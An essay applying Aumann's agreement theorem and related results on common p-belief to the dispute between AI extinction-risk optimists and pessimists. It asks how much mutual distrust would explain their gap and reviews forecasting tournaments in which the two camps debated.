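# Do AI risk optimists and pessimists regard each other as honest truth-seekers?

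## What agreement theorems assume about the people who disagree

AI experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, including extinction. Pessimists put the probability at roughly 10% or more, while optimists consider it very low, whatever they think of AI's other harms. Both camps include people who built the field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In autumn 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of driving humanity extinct within the next few decades (reported by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026). LeCun said in an interview that he was not worried about extinction "at all" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In a structured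 study, the median estimates of forecasters and AI risk specialists remained more than a hundredfold apart even after the two groups had debated the question.

The pessimists are not a fringe group either. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

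The two camps also disagree about each other. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and the quarrel that followed revived charges of hype, cult thinking and commercial capture. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger of extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, endorses the writer Cal Newport's view that Rationalism, the online movement to which much of the AI safety community belongs, is essentially a cult. David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means an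 industry or firm shaping regulation to suit itself, for instance to shut out rivals. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, makes a similar charge against the other side, arguing that industry insiders and political groups with interests of their own are amplifying the attacks on people who warn about AI.

A theorem in probability theory shows how the accusations bear on the technical question, because how far an opponent's opinion should change yours depends on what you think of the opponent.

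### Aumann's theorem

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), any difference in credence can count as a disagreement, even between people who both think a claim false. That usage suits the AI debate, where Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 15% and an optimist might put it at 0.1%, but both think humanity will probably survive. The theorem covers only disagreements about what is true, not about what to do. Two people who both put extinction at 5% might still disagree about slowing AI down, because one cares more about the medicines a delay would postpone.

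A prior is the credence a person would hold before seeing any of the relevant evidence. Two people have a common prior if they would hold the same credences whenever they had the same information. Any disagreement between them then comes from having different information.

The remaining term, common knowledge, requires more than everyone knowing a fact. Everyone must also know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) explains the idea with a puzzle about children who have been playing in mud. Suppose two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Each knows that at least one forehead is muddy, but she doesn't know that the other knows it, because if her own forehead is clean, the other sees no mud. A teacher then announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks any child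 who knows that her own forehead is muddy to stand. Neither does. Each child then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have stood, so both stand when the teacher asks again. Both already knew what the teacher announced, but the announcement made it common knowledge, which let them work out that their own foreheads were muddy.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their credences in some event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal, even if the two people reached them from quite different evidence.

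Aumann's proof is short. He called the mathematics trivial and wrote that he published it "with some diffidence". Call the two people Ann and Bob, and let S be the smallest set of possible worlds that is common knowledge between them. Ann's information divides S into pieces, according to what she might have learned. Her credence in the event must be the same number, q, in every piece, or it would not be common knowledge. The event's probability in S as a whole is therefore also q. Bob's information divides S into different pieces, but by the same reasoning his credence, r, is also the event's probability in S. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability in S, so q = r.

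Aumann explains in half a sentence how two people's credences could become common knowledge: they tell each other their credences and trust each other. In the dispute over AI, the two sides can easily tell each other their credences but have difficulty trusting each other.

### Ann and Bob

An example of Aumann's, with names added and the conversation spelled out, shows how heavily agreement depends on trust. Four states of the world, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely, and the question is whether the true state belongs to the event {1, 4}. Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. Each knows how the other gets information but not what the other learned. Suppose the true state is 1. Ann then knows that the state is 1 or 2, so her credence in the event is 1/2. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his credence is 1/3.

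Ann knows that Bob's credence is 1/3, because it would be 1/3 in both of the states she considers possible, and Bob knows that Ann's would be 1/2 whichever pair she saw. They still disagree, and Aumann included the case to show that knowing each other's credences is not enough to guarantee agreement. Here, Bob does not know that Ann knows his credence, because he cannot exclude state 3. In that state, Ann would have seen {3, 4} and would not have known whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

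Ann and Bob now take turns announcing their probabilities. Ann says 1/2, and Bob learns nothing from it. Bob says 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4, because he would have said 1 there. Ann already knew the state wasn't 4, so she says 1/2 again. This second answer tells Bob that the state isn't 3 either. In state 3, Ann would have started with {3, 4}, ruled out 4 after hearing Bob, and said 0. Bob is left with states 1 and 2, so he moves to 1/2. They now agree, though neither has shown the other any evidence.

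Bob revised his opinion because Ann didn't change hers. If an able and honest opponent has heard your opinion and still holds her own, that is evidence for her view, even if she gives no reasons.

But Bob's last step depends entirely on what he thinks of Ann. Suppose he gives only probability h to her being honest, and expects that otherwise she would say 1/2 whatever she had seen. Just before she repeats herself, he gives states 1, 2 and 3 a third each. In states 1 and 2 she would say 1/2 in any case. In state 3 she would say it only if she were not honest, which has probability 1 − h. State 1 is the only one of the three in which the event occurs, and by Bayes' rule Bob's credence in it becomes

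1 / (1 + 1 + (1 − h)) = 1 / (3 − h).

If Bob is certain that Ann is honest (h = 1), he moves all the way to 1/2. At h = 0.9 he moves to about 0.48, and at h = 0.5 to 0.4. At h = 0 he stays at 1/3, however often Ann repeats herself. So whenever h is below 1 they still disagree, even though Ann is honest and Bob has made no arithmetic mistake. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, which assumes that both credences are common knowledge, because when Bob doubts Ann, they share knowledge of what she said but not of her credence.

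In that calculation, Ann can fail to be "honest" in several ways. If she says 1/2 in state 3, when the evidence supports 0, she may be lying, she may have talked herself out of a conclusion she dislikes, or she may have failed to work it out. Bob's calculation is the same in every case, because he only needs to know how reliably her words reflect what she has seen. The cases call for different remedies, though. A private conversation might expose a lie, but it would not correct a belief that Ann sincerely holds for bad reasons.

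### Which assumptions matter

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, reviewed nearly three decades of follow-up work and found that the theorem can hold even for people who reason imperfectly. The two people need not know each other's exact estimates. If it is common knowledge that one estimate is at least as high as the other, the two must be equal. Nor do they need to know every logical truth. They can be heavily biased, provided that some part of each person distrusts the rest and corrects for its biases. Slight doubts about each other's honesty allow only slight disagreement.

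They also don't have to begin with common knowledge of each other's views, since conversation can produce it. Aaronson recounts a result by the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis that if there are finitely many possible states, two people with a common prior who keep announcing their credences will agree after finitely many rounds. Oddly, Ann's best forecast of Bob's next credence must equal her own current one, because if she expected his to be lower, she would already have a reason to lower hers.

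Disputes about AI don't follow this pattern. Hinton first put the risk at about 10% in 2023 and raised his estimate a year later, and anyone could have predicted that LeCun would next put it much lower. So at least one of the theorem's conditions must not hold.

The common prior is one candidate, and Cowen and Hanson found that it was the assumption that could not be relaxed. Aumann took it from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann allowed that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He thought this evidence inconclusive because one can respect a person's acumen and still suspect a systematic bias in how that person arrives at a probability.

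Theorists have never settled how far rational priors can differ. Some allow no difference at all, while others hold that priors, like tastes, are beyond criticism. Cowen and Hanson point out that human DNA has far too few bits to encode a separate opinion on every topic people can argue about, so inborn differences must be general. Nobody is born with a view about superintelligent machines, so if optimists and pessimists do start from different priors, the difference probably lies in something broader, such as how far to trust a long chain of argument, or in a self-favoring prior, which is a belief held without evidence that one reasons better than other people.

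Otherwise, once the two sides have heard each other out, what is left to explain a standing disagreement is a failure of trust.

### The parts of mutual regard

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement honest when the disputants respect each other's relevant abilities, and each believes the other's stated view is as close to the truth as the other could get with the evidence and effort at hand. People with a common prior cannot knowingly have an honest disagreement. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most real disagreements are dishonest, by which they mean that people break standards of reasoning they hold everyone else to, not that people lie.

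Their definition conflates three qualities that one person can credit another with. Sincerity means stating the credence one actually holds. Truth-seeking means forming beliefs to be accurate rather than to serve income, status or belonging. Competence means being informed about the question and able to reason well about it. Two sides have mutual regard when each credits the other with all three and knows that the other does the same.

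Competence depends on evidence as well as intelligence. Aumann imagines two people who begin with no idea how a coin is weighted and each toss it privately. A single toss that lands heads justifies a credence of 2/3 that the next one will too, and so do four tosses with three heads. Someone who hears only "2/3" cannot tell how much evidence supports it, and so cannot tell how far to adjust their own credence. A stranger's 15% estimate for extinction is even harder to interpret, because it might be based on ten years of work or an afternoon of worry.

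Bias can be a lack of competence or a failure to seek the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists it with ability, evidence, background knowledge and time spent, among the things that determine who is more likely to be right. Aumann had two kinds in mind. One is the systematic errors of judgment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented. Someone who makes such errors, for example by misjudging small probabilities in the way most people do, lacks competence. The other, which Tversky suggested to him in conversation, is the habit of disregarding information that is unpleasant or does not fit what one already thinks. Someone who does this with unwelcome evidence is not seeking the truth, however able they are.

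Such a person can be entirely sincere. Cowen and Hanson observe that people who complain about self-serving opinions usually mean that someone honestly believes something convenient without good reason. The best salesmen believe in their product whether it is good or bad. Much of the argument about AI goes wrong because one side proves that its members mean what they say, when the other side doubted whether they had good reasons for their beliefs.

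### What the accusers deny

The three charges amount to different verdicts on an opponent, and commercial capture comes in two versions.

| Charge | What the accuser alleges | What the accuser denies |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Companies talk of extinction because it advertises the power of their product | Sincerity |
| Commercial capture, deliberate | People state a view of the risk they do not hold, to get the rules they want | Sincerity |
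| Commercial capture, unwitting | Income has shaped what people really believe | Truth-seeking |
| Cult thinking | Members adopt the group's conclusions in order to belong, or lack the knowledge to test them | Truth-seeking or competence |

Karpf is the clearest case of an accuser who grants only that the other side is sincere. He writes that the insiders who warn of extinction believe what they are saying, and points out that they work in the labs themselves. But he calls them ideologues who have talked themselves into an extreme set of conclusions. He also thinks the warnings feed another round of marketing hype, but as a byproduct. This weaker form of the hype charge concerns the effect of the warnings and doesn't deny anything about the people who give them.

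LeCun takes a similar but harsher position. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was "completely deluded", and that talk of AI killing everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. This fits badly with Sacks's accusation that a company was carrying out a strategy, because a deluded man believes what he says. An optimist who wants to repeat both claims has to argue for the unwitting version of capture, in which money has distorted a sincere belief.

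Other critics question competence. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan said that many of the young people who hold these discussions at AI companies are naive and are not really engineers. He also questioned the truth-seeking of those who resign, saying they know they will attract attention and get to feel virtuous. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against what he calls lies about Coxon's career and accepts him as a witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think, but says that some of Coxon's other claims lie outside his expertise. In the terms of the example, Bob can give Ann a high h on one subject and a low h on another.

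The accusations against optimists are about money. Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, leaving the reader to infer a connection. Johnston criticizes the people who promote the backlash, but even if he is right about them, that doesn't make a researcher who reached an optimistic view independently any less credible.

Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, raised a different problem in September 2026, when he said that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. According to 凤凰网, he says that nobody knows how serious the risk is, and he gives a number to convey that it is serious, comparing it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. That isn't deceitful, but the theorem applies to best estimates, and a listener who hears that a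 number is partly meant to get attention has less reason to move towards it.

The last element of mutual regard, each side knowing that the other trusts it, can fail separately. Suppose Bob privately sets h at 0 while Ann assumes that he trusts her. She repeats 1/2, he repeats 1/3, and she concludes that he has missed an elementary inference. She will think him slow or stubborn, although he reasoned correctly from what he believed about her. An open accusation removes that confusion. Sacks posted his on X, where Anthropic's staff could read it and see that everyone else was reading it too. Like the teacher's announcement to the children, such a post can turn a private suspicion into common knowledge. But each side then has a ready explanation for why the other won't change its mind, and learns very little from the fact that it hasn't.

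## How much distrust it takes to explain the gap

In the structured study of forecasters and AI risk specialists, the pessimists' median probability of a catastrophe was 20% after the debate, and the optimists' was 0.12%. If the two groups share a prior, distrust must explain that gap, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum distrust needed to produce it.

### When honesty is only probable

Cowen and Hanson claim that a small chance of a confounding factor allows only a proportionately small difference of opinion. A confounding factor here is anything that breaks the link between what a person says and what her evidence supports. It could be a lie or error that makes Ann's word unreliable, a misheard remark, or a word like "catastrophe" that the two sides use differently.

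The argument relies on the fact that a credence is a weighted average. Your credence in rain tomorrow must equal your credence in rain if a storm front arrives and your credence if it doesn't, weighted by how likely you think the front is. Suppose, then, that a pessimist and an optimist would both settle on the credence m if they were sure that no confounder was present, and that each gives probability q to there being one. If there is one, the pessimist would hold credence a and the optimist credence b. Their actual credences are

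pessimist: (1 − q)m + qa

optimist: (1 − q)m + qb

The terms in m cancel, leaving a difference of q(a − b). The most a − b can be is 1, so q must be at least as large as the gap. With credences of 20% and 0.12%, each side must think there is at least a 19.9% chance that something is wrong with what it hears from the other.

Ann and Bob's conversation follows the same rule. When Bob began with a 10% doubt about Ann's honesty, he ended at about 0.48 instead of 1/2. By then his doubt had grown to 1/7, because Ann was certain to repeat "1/2" only if she was dishonest. His estimate should be 1/2 if she is honest and 1/3 if she isn't, a difference of 1/6. One seventh of that difference is about 0.024, so he stopped that far short of 1/2.

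The 19.9% figure is a strange minimum because it requires a = 1 and b = 0, so the pessimist would have to be certain of catastrophe whenever the optimist's word was unreliable. If she instead put the probability of catastrophe at 40% in that case, and the optimist still put it at zero, q would be about one half.

### Common p-belief

A single number q is a crude summary because people can have doubts at several levels. A pessimist may trust an optimist completely and still suspect that he doesn't trust her. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) deals with this by replacing knowledge with p-belief, where a person p-believes a claim if her credence in it is at least p. The claim is common p-belief between two people if each p-believes it, each p-believes that the other does, and so on at every further level.

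Suppose two people have a common prior, and a statement of their credences, such as "the pessimist is at 20% and the optimist is at 0.12%", is common p-belief between them. Monderer and Samet proved that their credences then differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman lowered the limit to 1 − p in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) and showed that no lower limit holds in general. At p = 1 both limits are zero, which is Aumann's result.

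Neeman's proof takes two sets of possible situations, one for each person. The pessimist's credence is the average probability of catastrophe across her set, and the optimist's is the average across his. Common p-belief guarantees that the overlap of the two sets makes up at least a fraction p of each. Let s be the probability of catastrophe within the overlap. Each credence is at least ps, which it equals if the overlap is exactly a fraction p of the set and catastrophe never happens in the rest. It is at most ps + (1 − p), which it equals if the overlap is that same fraction and catastrophe always happens in the rest. The two credences therefore differ by at most 1 − p.

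For credences of 20% and 0.12%, the 1989 limit caps p at about 0.90, and Neeman's limit lowers the cap to about 0.80. So at least one side must have about 20% doubt somewhere in the chain of beliefs about beliefs.

Neeman's example of a gap that reaches the limit, adapted to the AI dispute, has three possible worlds with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Catastrophe happens only in the third. The optimist learns only whether the world is the third, and the pessimist learns only whether it is the first. If it is the second, the optimist's credence in catastrophe is 0. The pessimist can rule out only the first world, and the second is four times as likely as the third, so her credence is 20%. She stays at 20% because she sees a one in five chance that the optimist knows catastrophe is coming. In this example, the optimist could resolve her uncertainty by telling her his credence. The gap would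 remain only if she believed he would say "0" in the third world too.

The limit can hold even though nobody can keep track of endless levels of belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) describes a case in which two people learn some extra detail about the state of the world, and an almost certain claim then stops being common p-belief for any p of a half or more, because their confidence breaks down one level at a time. But Morris also shows that approximate agreement needs only a much weaker condition, that the claim would be common p-belief if the two ignored some of their information. His case meets this condition, so the breakdown doesn't justify a large disagreement.

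Vague estimates don't do much to explain the gap either. Hinton gives a range, 10 to 20%, and many optimists say only that the risk is below 1%. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, proved that if two people with a common prior have common knowledge of the ranges in which their credences lie, the ranges must overlap. If they have only something close to common knowledge, there can be a gap between the ranges, but its maximum size shrinks as they get closer to common knowledge. The results also cover people who exchange estimates over a noisy channel. Some people refuse to put a number on the risk of extinction at all. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, replaced probabilities with "plausibility" values, which need not be numbers and can't always be ranked against each other, and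 worked out what conditions these values must satisfy for a version of Neeman's theorem to hold.

### Fiftyfold disagreements

These limits apply to the difference between two credences, which is a poor measure of disagreement when the risks are small. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 5% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. With eight billion people alive, that means 400 million expected deaths for the pessimist and 8 million for the optimist, and they will want very different policies. Yet the gap is only 4.9 percentage points, so about 5% distrust could be enough to explain it, and p could be as high as 0.95.

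The optimist's 0.1% is a weighted average that includes the term (1 − q)m, so m can't be more than 0.1% divided by 1 − q, which is 0.105% at q = 5%. If 5% distrust explains the gap, then the pessimist agrees that she would lower her estimate to about 0.1% if she could trust the optimist, and nearly all of her 5% comes from the possibility that the optimist can't be trusted. I doubt that many pessimists see their own estimates this way.

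Now suppose the pessimist has no doubts about the optimist, so her 5% is already the credence an honest exchange would produce. The optimist's 0.1% must then be at least (1 − q) times 5%. This means 1 − q is at most 2%, so he must be at least 98% sure that the pessimist's word is no guide to the truth.

| Credences | Only the pessimist distrusts; without trust she would be certain of catastrophe | Only the pessimist distrusts; without trust she would hold twice her stated credence | Only the optimist distrusts |
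|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 20% | 50% | at least 99.4% |
| 5% and 0.1% | 5% | 50% | at least 98% |

So moderate distrust can keep a pessimist at 20%, but it can't keep an optimist at 0.12% unless he expects an honest exchange to end near his own figure. If he expects it to end at even 1%, he has to be at least 88% sure that the pessimists are unreliable. He needs this much distrust because his estimate is so close to zero, which isn't evidence that the pessimists are right. Someone who was 99.9% sure of catastrophe would also need strong distrust to keep that estimate after hearing from an opponent at 80%.

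The optimist doesn't have to think that pessimists lie, either. He may be almost certain that their argument contains a mistake, which is a judgment of their competence on this question. But if both sides have the same priors, he can't consistently put the risk at 0.1% while saying that the pessimists are probably reasoning well from good evidence and expecting them to stay at 5% once the two sides trust each other.

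### Biases a listener can correct

So far, a confounder has been either present or absent. But much of the bias people allege in the AI debate is a matter of degree, and in those cases it matters a great deal whether the listener knows how large the bias is.

In the four-state example, if Ann habitually adds 1/4 to her credence before stating it and Bob knows this, he loses no information. In state 1 she says 3/4, he subtracts 1/4, and they end up agreeing on 1/2 as before. But suppose she is equally likely to add nothing or 1/2, and Bob can't tell which. When she repeats her estimate at the end and he hears "1/2", she may believe 1/2, or she may believe 0 and be exaggerating. His credence stays at 1/3, as if she had said nothing.

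Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose Bob's evidence and Ann's are independent and equally precise, with an error variance of 1 on some convenient scale, such as the logarithm of the odds. Her bias has an average that Bob knows and a variance v around that average. His best course is to subtract the average and give what remains a weight of

1 / (2 + v)

and his own estimate the rest. When v is 0, so that he knows the bias exactly, she gets half the weight, however large the bias is. At v = 2 she gets a quarter and at v = 8 a tenth. Her weight never reaches zero for any finite v.

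A charge of hype therefore doesn't justify ignoring the speaker. If AI companies are known to multiply the risk by five, an executive who says 20% is telling you 4%, which is still more than thirty times the optimists' median. If nobody knows how much they exaggerate, the figure deserves less weight. To justify giving it no weight, a critic has to show that the executive would have said 20% whatever the evidence. Even that wouldn't lower anyone's estimate below what it was before the executive spoke, which is why Bob stays at 1/3 when h = 0.

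### The rational core

People can correct their own biases as well as those of others. Cowen and Hanson compare a person to a corporation full of irrational employees whose chief executive is a truth-seeking Bayesian. The chief executive treats the employees' reports as data and tries to allow for their biases before the company makes an official statement. Many of the corrections will be wrong, but the statements are still rational. Two companies run this way would not knowingly go on disagreeing if each knew how the other was run. A person with such a "rational core" can have any number of biases elsewhere in her mind.

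The same reasoning applies to influences that aren't exactly biases, such as mood, recent reading or a favorite style of analysis. A truth-seeker who doesn't know which frame of mind is most reliable should want to average over many. Other people's opinions come from other frames of mind, so they are useful to her even when those people have no evidence she lacks.

Cowen and Hanson also cite a result of Hanson's about people who try to come as close as they can to being perfect Bayesians but can't do all the calculations. If such people make a few simple calculations and still agree to disagree about a fact, they would also agree to disagree about something to which private information is irrelevant, such as the result of a long computation. Having seen different evidence therefore can't fully explain their disagreement.

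This raises the standard of proof for charges of commercial capture and cult thinking. Income and loyalty bias nearly everyone's opinions, so pointing out that they influence an opponent doesn't show that she fails to check her thinking for bias. The accuser must show that too, which is much harder, and he would have to be willing to test himself the same way.

### Rational people who still disagree

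The results above assume it is common knowledge that each side updates rationally from the shared prior. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that whenever either knows something, she knows that she knows it, and that both update only on what is true. Lederman builds cases in which all four conditions hold but one is not common knowledge. In each case, the two people disagree despite having a common prior and common knowledge (or at least common belief) of each other's credences.

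In his first case, there are six states, numbered 1 to 6, and two people estimate the probability that the number is even. A woman called Evens considers all six equally likely and learns whether the state is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, so her estimate is always 1/2. A man called Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. If he always shared her prior, he would say 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second, and she could work out from his answer which half the state was in. But in the second half his prior is different and makes state 5 four times as likely as any other, so he says 1/3 there too.

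Suppose the true state is 1. Odds and Evens then have the same prior, both know it, and both reason faultlessly. Still, Evens stays at 1/2 and Odds stays at 1/3, and this is common knowledge. This can happen because Odds can't rule out state 3, in which Evens would think she might be in state 4, where their priors differ. So Odds knows that they share a prior, but he doesn't know that she knows it.

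Another of Lederman's cases is closer to the AI dispute. One person, called Yes, is certain of a claim and would be just as certain if it were false. Another, called Maybe, considers both possibilities open. Suppose the claim is that AI will not cause a catastrophe, that it is true, and that their shared prior gives it 80%. Yes is then an optimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0%, and Maybe is a pessimist who puts it at 20%. Neither believes anything false. Yes's certainty gives Maybe no information, because Yes would be certain either way. Lederman calls this perhaps the most intuitive way for rational people to agree to disagree, since we very often think that others may be mistaken.

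Do these cases undermine the idea that small doubts permit only small gaps? I don't think so, because the doubts in them are large. Maybe gives a 20% chance to Yes being mistaken, which is exactly the size of the gap. In the first case, the shared prior gives a 50% chance that Odds has the strange prior. We can make that less likely by giving states 1 and 2 a probability of 45% each, states 3 and 4 each 4%, and states 5 and 6 each 1%, and adjusting the strange prior so that Odds still gives one answer throughout. The chance that he has it is now 6%. Evens remains at 1/2, Odds moves to about 0.48, and the gap falls from 17 points to 2. Doubts about rationality thus seem to work much like doubts about honesty. (The theorem of Pawlowitsch and colleagues is no direct reply to Lederman, because they weaken common knowledge of the credences and leave common knowledge of rationality in place.)

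Lederman does establish that a lasting disagreement need not be anyone's fault. Optimists and pessimists could all be rational, and all know that everyone else is too, yet still disagree because each side is unsure whether the other considers it rational.

### Different priors

Different prior odds could explain the gap without any distrust. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on how strongly it favors one answer. If two people see the same evidence and agree on how strong it is, the factor is the same for both, and the ratio between their odds never changes. The pessimists' credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and the optimists' 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. The pessimists' odds are about 208 times the optimists', so if both groups saw the same evidence and agreed on its strength, their prior odds must have differed by that factor too.

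People in this position could think each other perfectly honest and able. As Cowen and Hanson point out, Bayesians with different priors know each other's priors, so each could predict what the other would conclude from the same information. Their disagreement wouldn't surprise them, and they would have no reason to talk of hype or cults. Many people in the AI debate do talk this way, which is some evidence that they don't see their dispute as a difference in priors, though they could be wrong about that.

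Theorists disagree about how much small differences between priors affect agreement. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, argues that the agreement results are quite robust and that giving up the common prior does not allow "virtually any outcome". Bach and Perea, in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, consider people whose prior is a ranked list, in which lower entries matter only when the higher ones give no guidance. They find that two such people can have common knowledge of completely opposed credences even if their priors differ only slightly, far down the list. Hellman's result does little to explain a factor of 208, which is hardly a small departure from a common prior. Bach and Perea's result might help explain it if superintelligent machines are so far outside ordinary experience that people have to fall back on assumptions they never otherwise use.

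Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, gives a reason to doubt that asking people what they think of each other can settle the matter. The result covers any two people with different priors, as long as neither rules out anything the other considers possible and the model has finitely many states. Lipman proved that one can construct another pair who do share a prior and who have the same beliefs as the first pair, the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any chosen finite level, so no questionnaire of finite length could tell the two pairs apart.

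An experiment that changes how much the two sides trust each other has a better chance of showing whether distrust explains the gap. People who spend weeks going through an opponent's arguments should find it easier to tell whether she is lying or has made a careless mistake. If suspicion caused the gap and turns out to be unfounded, the two sides' credences should move closer together. If different priors caused it, the two sides could come to respect each other a great deal while their credences barely change.

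## What happened when forecasters and AI risk experts were made to argue it out

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, has twice come close to running that experiment. Its first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, the 169 participants were 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts, argued about them and revised them, with incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

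The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

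Critics offered several explanations for this, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues set out to test in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant said they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Another complained that his team talked less and less over the months. If these critics were right, people who knew the subject better and had more time for it should have come closer to agreement.

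### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

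Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 pessimists, whom they call "concerned", and 11 optimists, whom they call "skeptics". The optimists were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The pessimists were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended them, as did others in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

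The participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist 31. The optimists had more to read, starting with a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. So the project did more to teach the optimists the pessimists' case than the other way round.

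Participants argued mostly on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four.

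| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Pessimists, start | Pessimists, end | Optimists, start | Optimists, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The ratio of the pessimists' odds to the optimists' fell from about 333 to 208.

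Nearly all of the narrowing in percentage points came from the pessimists. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were beginning to talk about regulation. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. These people were responding to the news, and might have made the same changes without meeting the optimists.

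Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, which might have come from the discussions. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a future in which AI takes control without destroying humanity, and the last gave no reason. None of the five who explained themselves cited the fact that able people on the other side still disagreed, which was the evidence that moved Ann's and Bob's views closer together in their conversation.

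Five optimists raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. The optimists' median estimate rose slightly, while their mean fell.

### How well each side knew the other's case

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The pessimists reported that optimists think extinction would take many unprecedented failures, that killing every human is very hard, that the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The optimists had said much the same. The optimists reported that pessimists think AI is improving fast, that nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that competing companies are tempted to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a failure to engage with the arguments is probably not the main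 reason for the disagreement.

The optimists' version of the pessimists' case left out the first argument on the pessimists' own list, which was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project. The omission matters because the argument mirrors the optimists' own leading one. Each side treats the outcome it expects as the default and thinks the other outcome would require a long chain of events. An optimist who doesn't understand this will think the pessimist is making an elementary mistake by multiplying doubtful steps together and getting too large a number.

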